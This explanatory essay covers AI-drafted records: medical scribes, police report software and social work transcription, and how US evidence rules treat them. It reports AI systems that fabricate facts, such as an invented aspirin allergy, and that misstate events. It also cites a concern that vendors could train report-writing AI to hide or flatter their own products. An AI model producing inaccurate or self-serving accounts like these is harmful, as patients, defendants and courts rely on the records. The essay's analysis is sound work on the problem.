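# Reliability standards for AI-generated summaries that become records of fact

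## What happens when an AI summary becomes the record?

An AI-drafted record is a note, report or minute that an AI system drafts and an organisation files as the account of an event. Clinics use them for medical visits, police departments for arrests and call-outs, and local councils for social workers' meetings with families. A device records people talking, speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) condenses the transcript into the form the profession expects. A person then reads the draft, makes any changes they think it needs, and signs it. In medicine, a product that records, transcribes and drafts is called an AI scribe.

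People have always written up such encounters from memory or notes, and have always made mistakes. When an AI system writes the summary, the person who signs it did not compose it. This matters most after the summary is filed. The reader of a draft can usually ask someone who was in the room, but once the summary becomes a record, people who were not there take it as what happened.

The practice has spread fast, though the counts vary in quality. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of US physicians reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) puts use at 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and at more than 2.5 million patient encounters at the health provider Kaiser Permanente over the 14 months to December 2024.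 In Britain, 98% of general practitioners have access to AI transcription through one software platform, according to the charity CARE, but they don't necessarily use it. Social workers in 85 local authorities had one transcription tool in 2025, as Parker (2026) reported in *Scribe and prejudice?*, citing research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Police use is the hardest to measure. Axon, the dominant American maker of body cameras, sells a tool named Draft One that writes reports from the cameras' audio. A company spokesperson told Proof News, for *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, that the tool had been used for 100,000 incident reports in its first year. Axon's president said on the company's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that nearly all large US police agencies now include AI in their purchases. That is a vendor's claim about sales of any AI product,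 and agencies don't always use what they buy. The police in Kennewick, Washington, for example, had bought the features without turning them on. Outsiders can't easily get better figures. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, tried to get AI-drafted reports from the police in Lafayette, Indiana, the department answered that it had no way to search for them.

### From the conversation to the first draft

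In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded, simulated or specially written consultations through three commercial AI scribes and compared the notes with the transcripts. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb and wrist still, but almost immediately changed the plan to a wrist brace, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note still read "Thumb spica applied", a mistake that two of the three products made. No real patients took part in the study, so the error did not enter anyone's medical record, but clinics do use these products.

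The recording at the start of the chain is already incomplete, because a microphone picks up what people say but not what they do. If the clinician had silently put the splint back in the drawer and reached for the brace, the audio would contain the proposal but no retraction, and checking the summary against it would not reveal the error. Police cameras record video, but the COPS Office (2025), the US Justice Department's community policing office, described report-writing software that uses only the audio. How much the missing video matters depends on the task. Fox and colleagues cite a simulated medication-history study by Menz and colleagues in which video capture eliminated almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone.

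Next, speech-recognition software produces a transcript, which is meant to record speech word for word but can contain errors. CARE, citing interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, reports that one British social worker found "fishfingers or flies or trees" in a transcript where a child had been talking about their parents fighting. Plausible errors are worse because they are harder to notice than nonsense like this. In one of the notes that Fox and colleagues examined, Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. This looks like a transcription error, though the later summary step could also have caused it.

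If the transcript of the splint consultation dropped the word "not", the clinician's correction would become a confirmation, and a summary that followed the transcript exactly would still be wrong about the conversation. Anyone who checks a note against a faulty transcript will miss any errors the note copied from it. The source of a record, meaning what a person can check it against, is therefore the recording, or the transcript only if no recording survives.

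However, speech recognition can't fully explain the splint error, because one of the two products that made it received the finished transcript as text, including the retraction. That product's error came at the next step, where a language model turns the transcript into a summary, a shorter text that leaves out some of what people said and arranges the rest under headings.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at UCSF, regards the ability to select what matters from a conversation as the real achievement of the newer tools. In an example from Medical Economics, a patient mentions chest pain, talks about a grandchild's soccer match, and minutes later mentions shortness of breath. The software puts the two symptoms together and leaves out the soccer, as a good human note-taker would. But people correct themselves in conversation, and a correction makes sense only after the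 statement it corrects. A summary that groups statements by topic loses their order, so it sometimes fails to show that the speaker withdrew one of them.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a summary states what its source supports and keeps what matters in it. A summary can fall short of it in several ways, all of which Fox and colleagues found in real products' notes:

- A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement that nothing in the source supports. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible on the recording, and the note listed a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.
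- An omission is something the source establishes, and the record needs, that the record leaves out. A clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis; the note kept the advice and had no diagnosis.
- A distortion is something in the source that the record states wrongly. An ECG (a heart tracing) that the patient still had to arrange with reception went down as performed in clinic that day.

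The splint error is a distortion under these definitions, because the clinician did mention a splint. Fox and colleagues had trouble placing it in the finer scheme they took from earlier studies. The software treated a withdrawn remark as the final decision, but it did not invent the device or turn a yes into a no. All the instances came from this one consultation, so the case shows that the mistake can happen but not how often.

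Fixed templates may add to the problem, because they have a place for details such as the patient's name whether or not anyone said them audibly. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes social care tools that fit assessment meetings into standardised templates, and medical notes also have fixed sections. In one case where the patient's name was inaudible, a scribe entered "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. A blank, or a note that the recording was unclear, would have been more informative.

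### From the first draft to the file

The first draft is the language model's text before any person has edited it. The error is easy to fix at this point because the clinician was there, knows that the patient left in a brace, and can correct the line in a few seconds if they read it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 councils. Some said they spent a few minutes checking AI-generated notes, while others spent hours, and Parker finds it unclear how much checking the job requires. In *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work*, Eichler (2026) notes that the social workers also differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for overseeing them. Checking can catch serious errors. One social worker removed a report of suicidal thoughts from the record of a client who had not expressed any. Wachter doubts that people will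 keep checking this carefully, and asks whether anyone who has read 49 perfect notes will read the fiftieth with care.

Editing also mixes the software's words with the person's. A year later, it may be impossible to tell whether the scribe wrote the splint line or the clinician typed it in while thinking of the previous patient. In policing, EFF obtained public records from dozens of agencies that use Draft One and concluded that when a report contains an error, no record shows whether it came from the officer or the AI. According to Axon, as quoted by EFF, no copy of the draft is stored if an officer pastes it into another company's records system and closes the browser tab. Mark43, which supplies software to more than 300 public safety agencies, does keep logs of AI-assisted activity, according to Stateline's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*.

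The clinician then signs an attestation, which is a named person's statement that they have reviewed the record and that it is correct. This moves responsibility for the splint from the software to the clinician, but it does much less to show that anyone read the note. UCSF has no technical way to ensure that physicians read a note before signing it, and the signature looks the same whether they read it line by line or not at all.

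Once a note is filed, an error in it can affect billing, later treatment and lawsuits. In American health care, a medical coder reads the note and assigns the standard codes that go into the insurance claim, as *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) explains, a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. Newer tools may assign the codes without a human coder. A coder who reads the splint note will find a splint recorded as applied, and the insurer may then pay for one that the patient never had. Another clinician, seeing the same patient a month later with a thumb that still hurts, would reasonably believe that a splint had been tried and had not worked, and might move on to a more drastic treatment. If the patient sued over the treatment of the thumb, the court would have a signed note from the day of the visit that wrongly supported the clinician.

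In the other professions, people who were not present also rely on the records. Investigators, prosecutors and judges work from police reports. Parker warns that an error in a social work record could end up as evidence in court proceedings, some of which decide where a child lives.

Fox and colleagues found the mistake because they had the transcript, which people relying on the note may not have. In some of the notes, the splint line conflicted with the plan further down the page, but a reader who notices the conflict still has to guess which is right. GAO points out that some scribe tools may not store recordings and transcripts, which limits what a health care provider can check independently. Without them, the clinician has only their memory of one wrist among many, and they may well refresh that memory by reading the same note.

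### Faithful, true and adequate

Calling a record "accurate" can mean several things, including that it is faithful to what people said or that its claims are true. Someone with the recording can settle most questions about faithfulness by checking the record against it. The recording helps establish whether the claims are true only to the extent that the people on it were honest, well informed and audible.

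A patient with diabetes may recall a blood sugar result of 7.7% when the laboratory reported 8.7%. A note that attributes the lower figure to the patient's recollection is both faithful and true. A note that gives 7.7% as the result matches the conversation but has the wrong number for treatment. A summary can also be true but unfaithful to its source. In an example from Covering Companies' *Axon trades tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025), an officer says "drop the gun". The software might report those words, or it might infer that the suspect was armed. Even if that inference were true, it would be unfaithful to audio that contained only the command, because the officer could have been shouting at a man with a phone. In a criminal case, whether the suspect had a gun can be most of what the parties dispute.

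The line about the splint fails both tests, assuming the clinician fitted the brace as they said. Checking the line against the recording would have exposed the error, but it would not detect a case where the clinician said "brace" and then fitted a splint.

Whether a record is adequate is a separate question that depends on its purpose. The note that omits gastroenteritis might contain only true and faithful sentences. It would work as a reminder of the advice the patient received, but not for the next doctor, who has to see why the first one gave that advice. A short police narrative may be enough for a traffic citation, while a murder trial could depend on who said a sentence and in what words. The San Francisco police are testing Draft One on citations and lower-level cases (Axios, *What AI means for the future of policing*, 2026), where an imprecise sentence will usually do less damage.

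## Why do courts accept records written by people?

If the patient with the injured thumb sued, the clinic might offer the signed note as proof that the clinician had applied a splint. In an American court the note would be hearsay, meaning a statement that someone made outside the current trial and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 802 in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* bars hearsay from federal trials unless a statute or another rule allows it. State courts, which hear most malpractice and criminal cases, have their own rules, and many follow the federal ones closely.

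The advisory committee that drafted the federal rules explained its reasoning in notes reproduced in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). A witness may have seen an event badly, remembered it badly or described it badly. Courts try to expose those faults by having the witness swear an oath, testify in person and answer the other side's questions. A lawyer can ask a clinician whether they actually used a splint, but can't put that question to a written note. The committee was modest about how well this process works, calling faith in cross-examination a "belief, or perhaps hope".

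The advisory committee for the Federal Rules of Evidence thought that courts would be foolish to exclude all hearsay, since the alternative is sometimes no evidence at all. A clinician's note written on the afternoon of a visit may well be better evidence than the clinician's memory three years later. The rules therefore generally exclude hearsay but make exceptions for statements whose circumstances are supposed to make them trustworthy.

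### The business-records exception

The usual route for a clinical note is Rule 803(6), which covers records of acts, events, conditions, opinions and diagnoses, and applies to any organisation or occupation, whether or not it makes a profit. Judges once expected a party to produce, or account for, everyone who had gathered, passed on or written down the information. Congress dropped that requirement for federal courts in 1936. The party offering the record now has to lay a foundation, which is the showing a party must make before a court will admit an item of evidence. The rule has six parts, each with its own reason:

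- Someone made the record at or near the time of the event, while memories were fresh.
- The information came from someone with knowledge of the event, who either wrote the record or passed the information on. Otherwise the record could be a careful copy of a rumour.
- The organisation kept the record in the course of a regular activity. Employees have a duty to get such records right, and an employer who relies on them tends to find out when they are wrong.
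- Making that kind of record was a regular practice. Routine gives people habits of precision, and a routine entry is less likely than a special memo to serve somebody's purposes.
- A custodian of the records, or another qualified witness, confirms all this in court or in a signed certificate. A certificate spares the organisation the cost of sending a witness, and the other side gets notice and a chance to inspect the record.
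- The other side does not show that the source of the information, or the way someone prepared the record, makes it untrustworthy. A judge can therefore exclude a record that has the right form but looks unreliable.

In the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Rule 802. The Rule Against Hearsay* (2011), the trustworthiness condition does not specify which party has the burden of proof. A 2014 amendment put that burden on the party who objects to the record.

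In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a New York court relied on the requirement of a person with knowledge to exclude a police report that contained a bystander's account. The officer had a duty to write accurate reports, but the bystander had no duty to tell the officer the truth, so an accurate record of the account could still be false. Under Rule 805, a statement inside another statement needs its own hearsay exception. Patients' descriptions of their symptoms have one, because patients want the right treatment. According to the committee's notes, a patient's remark that a car hit them would qualify, but not a remark that the car ran a red light. LSU Law Center's *Entry in the Regular Course of Business* advises physicians to leave such material out of the chart, since investigating accidents is not part of their work. An AI scribe processes the whole conversation and may include the remark about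 the red light in the chart.

*Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) concerned a person's motive for making a record. After a collision at a railway crossing, the train's engineer gave the railroad an account of the accident, and he died before the trial. The railroad offered his report in its own defence. The Supreme Court upheld the decision to exclude it because the railroad had it made for use in litigation rather than for running the railroad. The appeals court had described the engineer's statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark, dissenting in the appeals court, objected that hardly a grocer's account book would pass such a test. The drafters of Rule 803(6) chose a compromise: courts presume that a routine record is admissible but can exclude it if how it was made suggests that it is unreliable.

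### Police reports and the right to confront witnesses

Rule 803(8) makes a separate exception for public records, on the assumption that officials do their duty and won't remember the details of each case without the file. In a criminal case, the exception does not cover what police officers observed. Members of Congress added that limit because they thought the hostility between police and suspect made an officer's observations during an arrest less reliable than those of other officials. Findings from an official investigation are admissible in civil cases, and against the government in criminal ones, but prosecutors can't use them against a defendant.

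The Sixth Amendment also limits what prosecutors can prove on paper, because it gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. A U.S. Courts agenda paper summarises *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) as holding that forensic certificates prepared for trial count as testimony. The analyst must therefore appear, unless the defendant was given notice and didn't demand it in time. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *May 7, 2026 Meeting* (2026), the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that prosecutors can't avoid this requirement by calling an expert who had no part in making the report. A records clerk can certify that a document is a genuine copy from the files, but can't testify in place of the person whose accusation it contains.

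In a criminal trial, the officer normally has to testify from memory rather than simply submit the report. The officer may reread the report to refresh that memory, and under Rule 612 the defence can then see it and ask about it. If the officer still can't recall the event well enough, Rule 803(5), on recorded recollection, allows the report to be read aloud to the jury. The officer must have made or adopted the report while the event was fresh in memory, and it must accurately reflect what the officer knew. The jury doesn't receive the document itself unless the defence offers it, which limits the weight the written version might otherwise carry.

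These protections apply to fewer proceedings than they seem to. Under Rule 1101, most of the evidence rules do not apply to arrest and search warrants, grand juries, preliminary examinations, bail or sentencing. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell of research on AI-assisted police reports, a report can affect the charges, the plea deal and the sentence. A defendant who pleads guilty may never have had the chance to challenge the report under the hearsay rules.

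### Who is the person with knowledge?

An AI-drafted clinical note easily meets several requirements of Rule 803(6). The scribe produces it within minutes, sooner than many clinicians would, and clinics keep such notes as part of ordinary care. A records manager can describe how the clinic makes and stores them. Before Congress enacted the rules in 1975, the Senate Judiciary Committee said that a party need not produce or even identify the person whose knowledge a record is based on, as long as the party shows that the organisation regularly bases such records on information from people who know the facts. A clinic could therefore lay the whole foundation for the splint note without mentioning the software, unless the patient's lawyer asked about it.

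If the lawyer did ask, the clinic would have to name someone with first-hand knowledge of the visit, which the software doesn't have. Under Rule 801, a "statement" is something a person asserts, so the first draft alone may not be hearsay, in which case the court would treat it as machine output under other rules.

The clinic can best argue that the clinician knew what happened and passed it on by speaking in front of the microphone. Courts have long accepted records that passed through several people, and the Senate committee mentioned an employer who dictates to a secretary. Some police software also comes close to dictation. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* describes some systems that have officers type in the relevant facts and others that ask them questions aloud. The most ambitious systems use body-camera recordings and don't involve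 the officer until there is a draft.

The comparison is weaker for a tool that listens in the background. People who dictate know they are making a record and choose their words for it. The clinician in the splint consultation was talking to a patient, and said the arm would get a brace instead of the thumb splint, but the note records the splint. No one with knowledge supplied the invented aspirin allergy in another note. An AI-drafted note can therefore mix information from a knowledgeable person with information that no person supplied, and someone who has only the finished note can't reliably separate the two.

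### Does signing turn the draft into the signer's statement?

Supporters of AI drafting can reply that it doesn't matter who composed the sentence, because the clinician read it, agreed with it and signed it. The Senate committee's comments on recorded recollection under Rule 803(5) support this argument. The committee wrote that a witness adopts a report, and can rely on it, even if the witness "merely examined it and found it accurate." It read the drafters' notes as suggesting that a document's accuracy matters more than who made it. This reasoning carries over fairly well to business records. Doctors have routinely reviewed and signed notes that human scribes and typists prepared for them. *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*, in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, describes clinicians reviewing and signing notes under federal Medicare regulations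 before the notes enter the official record.

In the Senate committee's version, though, the witness examines the document and finds it accurate, and a signature alone proves neither. Exterro, which sells software for legal evidence, describes a case in which a party used generative AI to summarise depositions, which are sworn testimony given before trial. He signed a declaration based on the summaries, and his lawyer filed it. Neither had checked the summaries against the transcripts, and opposing counsel found that the summaries quoted passages that did not exist. The court called this "unacceptable" and observed that the AI had invented facts, whereas the familiar problem had been invented law. By signing, the man became responsible for the statements, even though he did not know whether they were accurate.

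A clinician is better placed than that litigant because they were in the room and can compare the draft with their own memory. For a line they read and remember, such as the one about the splint, adoption does solve the problem, because the statement becomes theirs and a lawyer can question them about it. Adoption works less well for details they never noticed or that the draft omits. The strength of the adoption argument depends on how often signers check the draft, which is a factual question.

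Errors that a signer misses can also be used against them. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement by a party's own employee about a matter within their job is not hearsay when the opposing side offers it. A patient suing the clinic could therefore use the signed note without showing that anyone prepared it reliably. Rule 803(7) similarly allows a party to argue that something did not happen because it is missing from a record that would normally mention it. If an AI scribe leaves out a doctor's warning about a drug, the patient can offer the omission as evidence that the doctor never gave one.

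### Does routine show accuracy?

A clinic that uses an AI scribe at every visit can easily prove that making such notes is a regular practice, but it is less clear that this makes the notes accurate. The advisory committee listed several explanations people had given for the unusual reliability of business records: systematic checking, habits of precision that come from regularity, the experience of businesses that rely on the records, and the employee's duty to be accurate. These explanations describe people at work. A clerk who enters deliveries every day gets better at it, and may lose the job if the figures are wrong. A language model is not motivated by the risk of losing a job, and running it on another thousand visits does not in itself make it more accurate. If it tends to record abandoned plans as completed treatment, it will keep making that error with regular use.

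Critics can overstate the difference between AI drafts and records written by people. An organisation can check and rely on both. A doctor who finds a mistake in a colleague's AI-drafted note can still complain, and the colleague has the same licence and duty as before. Rule 803(6) does not require anyone to measure an error rate, whether a person or a computer made the record. The Senate committee's examples of records that could qualify included a computer printout, supported by testimony from a programmer or someone else who knew the system.

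A printout of a shipment record mostly reproduces what somebody entered. An AI scribe selects and rewords what people said, and can add sentences that have no basis in the conversation. The old reasons for trusting a routine record don't cover these new errors. Regular use of the scribe shows only that the clinic follows a routine. To infer that the notes are accurate, a court would need something more, such as evidence that the clinic compares them with recordings.

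Under Rule 803(6), the objecting party has to show that the note is untrustworthy, so the clinic does not have to produce that evidence at the start. *Electronic Health Records Systems* (2024) argued that such systems can depart so far from normal records management that lawyers can attack their contents as unreliable. When AI drafts the note, lawyers can also point to the product's known errors and any contradictions within the note. The most persuasive evidence would be the recording, which the clinic or its vendor controls if it still exists.

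### An AI-drafted police report under the same rules

A police report that software drafts from body-camera audio raises the problem in *Johnson v. Lutz*. The audio includes the suspect, neighbours and the dispatcher as well as the officer. A careful officer would write that a neighbour reported seeing a knife. If the summary omits the neighbour and states that the suspect had a knife, the neighbour's claim looks like the officer's own observation, and a reader can't see that it needs its own hearsay exception. An officer who didn't see the knife should catch this, but only if they notice that the attribution is missing.

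Some of what belongs in a police report is not in the audio. When courts decide whether force was justified, they rely heavily on what the officer perceived at the time. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, said in the Associated Press' *Judge warns of AI-written immigration use-of-force reports* (2025) that courts need "the specific thoughts of that specific officer". He was commenting on *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, a civil case about immigration agents' use of force. In a footnote to her November 2025 opinion, Judge Sara Ellis noted that an agent had given ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it for a report. The New Republic quoted her as writing that using ChatGPT this way undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" when compared with the camera footage. She was addressing the agents' credibility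 rather than the reports' admissibility, but her distrust of these official reports is still evidence that an officer's name on a report isn't enough to make a judge trust it.

A police records custodian has a harder task than one at a clinic that can describe its own note-taking. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) points out that the algorithms that select and organise the key details belong to the vendor, and that police cannot inspect them. The custodian can testify that an officer signed the report on a certain day, but cannot explain why the software included one remark and left out another. That testimony may be enough for a foundation under the Senate committee's relaxed reading, but it gives a judge little help if the defence then attacks the method of preparation.

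The interests of a software maker can give it a motive to distort AI-written police reports, even though the software itself has no fear of a complaint or a lawsuit, as an officer who has just used force may. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) warns on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union that companies selling police equipment could train their report-writing AI to hide the use of their products or make them look good. Axon sells both Tasers and Draft One. If a company did this, it would revive the concern about motive in *Palmer v. Hoffman*, but the motive would belong to a business the jury might never hear about.

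Adoption matters most under the rule on recorded recollection, because the officer will usually have to testify in a criminal trial. An officer who read the AI draft that evening and corrected it has a good claim to have adopted it. But by the time of trial, an officer who needs the rule has forgotten the event and may be able to say only that they always check their reports. The defence will want to know which sentences the officer wrote, and EFF found that a Draft One report often won't show this. *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*, an article in the Kiowa County Press, observes that AI generates most of the text even though officers sign it.

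Reading the draft may also change what the officer remembers. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. Errors in the report could distort what they remembered, and safeguards such as actively reviewing the report gave only partial protection, according to the conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* The participants had only read about the incident, so the memory of an officer who was there might be harder to distort. If it isn't, the officer could sincerely confirm a mistake the software introduced, and cross-examination is poor at exposing sincere mistakes.

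According to EFF, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, told police that it would not accept any narrative written with AI assistance, though it said it hoped such reports would become reliable.

### Summaries and their originals

Rule 1006 lets a party use a summary to prove the content of writings or recordings that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, such as ten thousand invoices. The originals must be admissible, the party must let the other side examine or copy them, and the judge may order the party to bring them to court. A recording of a short medical visit isn't voluminous, and a clinic would normally offer its note to prove what happened at the visit, not what the recording contains. Rule 1006 therefore doesn't govern most AI-drafted records. But it sets a stricter condition than Rule 803(6) for a very similar document, since the other side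 must be able to check the summary against the originals.

Rule 1002 normally requires a party who wants to prove what a recording contains to produce the recording. Rule 1004 allows other evidence when the originals are lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence destroyed the originals in bad faith. Routine deletion under a retention policy would not obviously count as bad faith.

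People may not be able to get recordings of themselves. Gail Renee Raphael asked for the ambient recording of her telehealth visit with a physician at The Vancouver Clinic, in Washington state. State law gives patients access to their health information, except material that a provider compiles and uses solely for purposes such as quality assurance or administration. A court decided that she had no right to the recording, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The decision was about patient access rather than discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit can demand relevant material from the other. Even in discovery, Bloomberg Law says, courts will have to work out who controls notes that a vendor holds.

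Judges have started to rule on related kinds of AI text. In *Dixon v. Royal Live Oaks Academy of the Arts* (2024), a federal court in South Carolina declined to consider automatically generated transcripts because they contained errors, Bloomberg Law reports. In September 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Florida rejected a translated text message as hearsay, according to *Magistrate Judge* (Mealey's, 2026). The translator had used AI and had also sent the original message, so he had an interest in how it read.

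*Waninger v. Marathon Engineering* may bring courts closer to addressing the problem of summaries. Lindsay Waninger says that her employer fired her in a video meeting while an AI note-taking app was running, and that the app kept recording after she left. A supervisor then allegedly said he hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". The law firm FordHarrison's commentary *Virtual Termination Meetings and AI* lists as an open question whether a court can admit an AI summary that is not word for word, and for what purpose. A court could admit the supervisor's own words against the company as a statement by its employee. If the only record were a summary, the court would first have to decide whether it contained his actual words, and a dispute like this could depend on whether he said "man" or "person".

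## When do courts accept what a machine produced?

If software wrote the line about the splint and the clinician signed it unread, it is hard to name a person who asserted that the patient got a splint. American courts have faced this problem with simpler machines. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of re-entering the United States illegally said that border agents had arrested him in Mexico. The prosecution offered a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack marking the spot. The federal appeals court reasoned that a tack placed by hand would be hearsay, because a person would be asserting the location. The program had placed this tack from coordinates, so no person had asserted anything and the hearsay rule did not apply. The court accepted that a program can malfunction, but said the authentication rules address that risk.

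In its May 2026 report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules gives a more practical reason why hearsay law fits AI badly. The remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could ask the AI scribe why it recorded a splint, but the answer would be newly generated text rather than a memory of the visit.

Falling outside the hearsay rule does not make a machine's output more reliable. The dispute shifts to rules about the process that produced the output, and those rules vary considerably in strictness.

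### Authentication asks for little

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must offer enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. The judge does not have to be convinced that it is genuine. For a machine's output, one way to meet this standard, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system and show that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an article in the Texas Law Review, quotes a committee memo that mentions electric scales and blood pressure machines as devices the rule would still cover. A technician can test a scale by putting a known weight on it. The nearest equivalent for an AI scribe is to compare a batch of its notes with recordings of the visits. A clinic manager's testimony that the notes are generally fine is much weaker evidence, though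 a lenient judge might accept it.

Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let the party replace the live witness with a certificate in which a qualified person states that an electronic process produces accurate results. The other side gets notice and a chance to object. The certificate settles only authenticity. Under the committee's note to the rule, the other side can still argue that the information is unreliable. The splint note would be authentic if it is the text the scribe produced for that visit, even though the patient went home in a brace.

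### Expert evidence and the known error rate

Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, requires more. The party offering the expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges assessing reliability to consider whether the technique has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the relevant field accepts it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must also assess the reliability of technical and other specialised testimony.

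The *Daubert* list is flexible, and the Court set no error rate above which a technique fails. A judge can admit a method with no published error rate if the other considerations favour it. Some of those considerations, such as whether standards control the technique's operation, would be awkward to apply to an AI scribe because a vendor can replace the underlying language model between one visit and the next. A study of last year's version may describe a product that the clinic no longer uses.

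A bigger difficulty is that Rule 702 is about witnesses. If an expert relies on AI to reach an opinion, the judge examines that reliance. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the rule does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output with only a certificate, or through an employee who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. A party with a doubtful tool could therefore face less scrutiny by not calling an expert.

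### Proposed Rule 707

The committee drafted a new rule, Rule 707, instead of amending Rule 702, which applies to experts of every kind and which it had changed as recently as 2023. The first draft, which Law360 quotes, covered "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness. The output had to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same content would fall under that rule when a witness gave it. The draft exempted basic scientific instruments. The committee voted 8–1 to publish it, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer.

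The draft rule went out for public comment in August 2025. Nobody had commented by November 5, when the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules met. By its May 2026 meeting, the committee had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, and it then rewrote the rule.

The revised draft applies to "a product of artificial intelligence" instead of anything a machine generates. It keeps the four requirements from Rule 702 and adds that the party offering the evidence must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" a court could rely on other proof. The party must also give the other side reasonable notice, so the two sides can argue about reliability before trial.

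The draft note that accompanies the rule matters more for AI-drafted records than the rule's text, because it says what a judge would look at:

- Are the inputs good enough to support the output? A court should ask, for example, whether the training data represent the population involved in the case.
- Has anyone validated the process in circumstances similar enough to the case?
- What records does the system keep, what does it delete, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
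- Have evaluators independent of the developer tested it, and do they and the opposing party have access to it, for instance through research licences that people can actually get?
- Has the opposing party received enough information about how and why the process works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose?

The note also says that when nobody can explain a system, as with large language models, a court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The draft gives no figure for "low". The tentative note that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) reported on after its November meeting contained similar language.

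The splint note would have difficulty meeting these tests. A lawyer could fairly ask how well findings from the simulated and scripted consultations that Fox and colleagues used apply to a noisy clinic where a worried parent is talking over the doctor. If the vendor deleted the recording, nobody can check the note against it. It may also be impossible to reproduce the note, since a language model can produce different text from the same input and the vendor may have retired the version used. The patient's lawyer would need access to a commercial product whose maker isn't a party to the case.

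Even a good validation study that found a low error rate would support trust in the notes as a group but do little to show whether a particular note contains an error. A breath test has the same limitation, but it yields one number, while a clinical note contains dozens of separate statements, and the lawsuit may depend on one of them.

### What happened in autumn 2026

The committee agreed in May 2026 that the revised rule would need a second round of public comment. It first wanted to hear from technology experts and others working on AI and law, as suggested by Judge James Dever, who chairs its supervising committee. It scheduled that discussion for its October 15 meeting in Boston, as listed in *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*, from the policy-tracking site PRIA. The discussion was to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to *Suggested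 Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers.

The outlook for the rule is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. The supervising committee next meets on January 5, 2027. Even if the project revives, the draft would need another round of comment and several more approvals before courts could apply it.

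### Would Rule 707 reach an AI summary?

The committee gives facial recognition and software that compares two works of art as examples of its concern. Neither is much like a note of a conversation, so whether the draft rule covers AI-drafted records has to be inferred from its wording. That wording suggests the rule would not cover most of what such a record contains.

The main obstacle to applying Rule 707 to these summaries is the condition that the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A medical student who had sat in on the splint consultation could testify without any expertise that the clinician proposed a splint and then chose a brace, because this only requires having been there and listened. The scribe's sentence about this would therefore fall outside Rule 707. So would the invented aspirin allergy, if the note presents it as the patient's answer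 to a question, and a neighbour's remark about a knife in a police report drafted from body-camera audio.

The draft rule would cover some lines in a record. If the clinician never stated a diagnosis and the software inferred one from the symptoms, a human witness would usually need medical training to offer the same conclusion. A billing code chosen by the software might be covered for similar reasons. Translation might be too, since Rule 604 requires a court interpreter to be qualified, and a scribe that turns a visit held in Spanish into an English note does an interpreter's work. A court that took the draft literally would have to go through the note line by line, applying the strict test to the software's medical inferences but not to its account of what people said. Yet a later reader of a summary is especially likely to miss errors about what people said.

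Courts routinely let ordinary witnesses summarise what they heard, so the argument that summarising is itself a skill is weak for the minutes of a social worker's meeting. It is reasonable for a specialist's note, because choosing what matters in a medical conversation arguably takes medical judgement.

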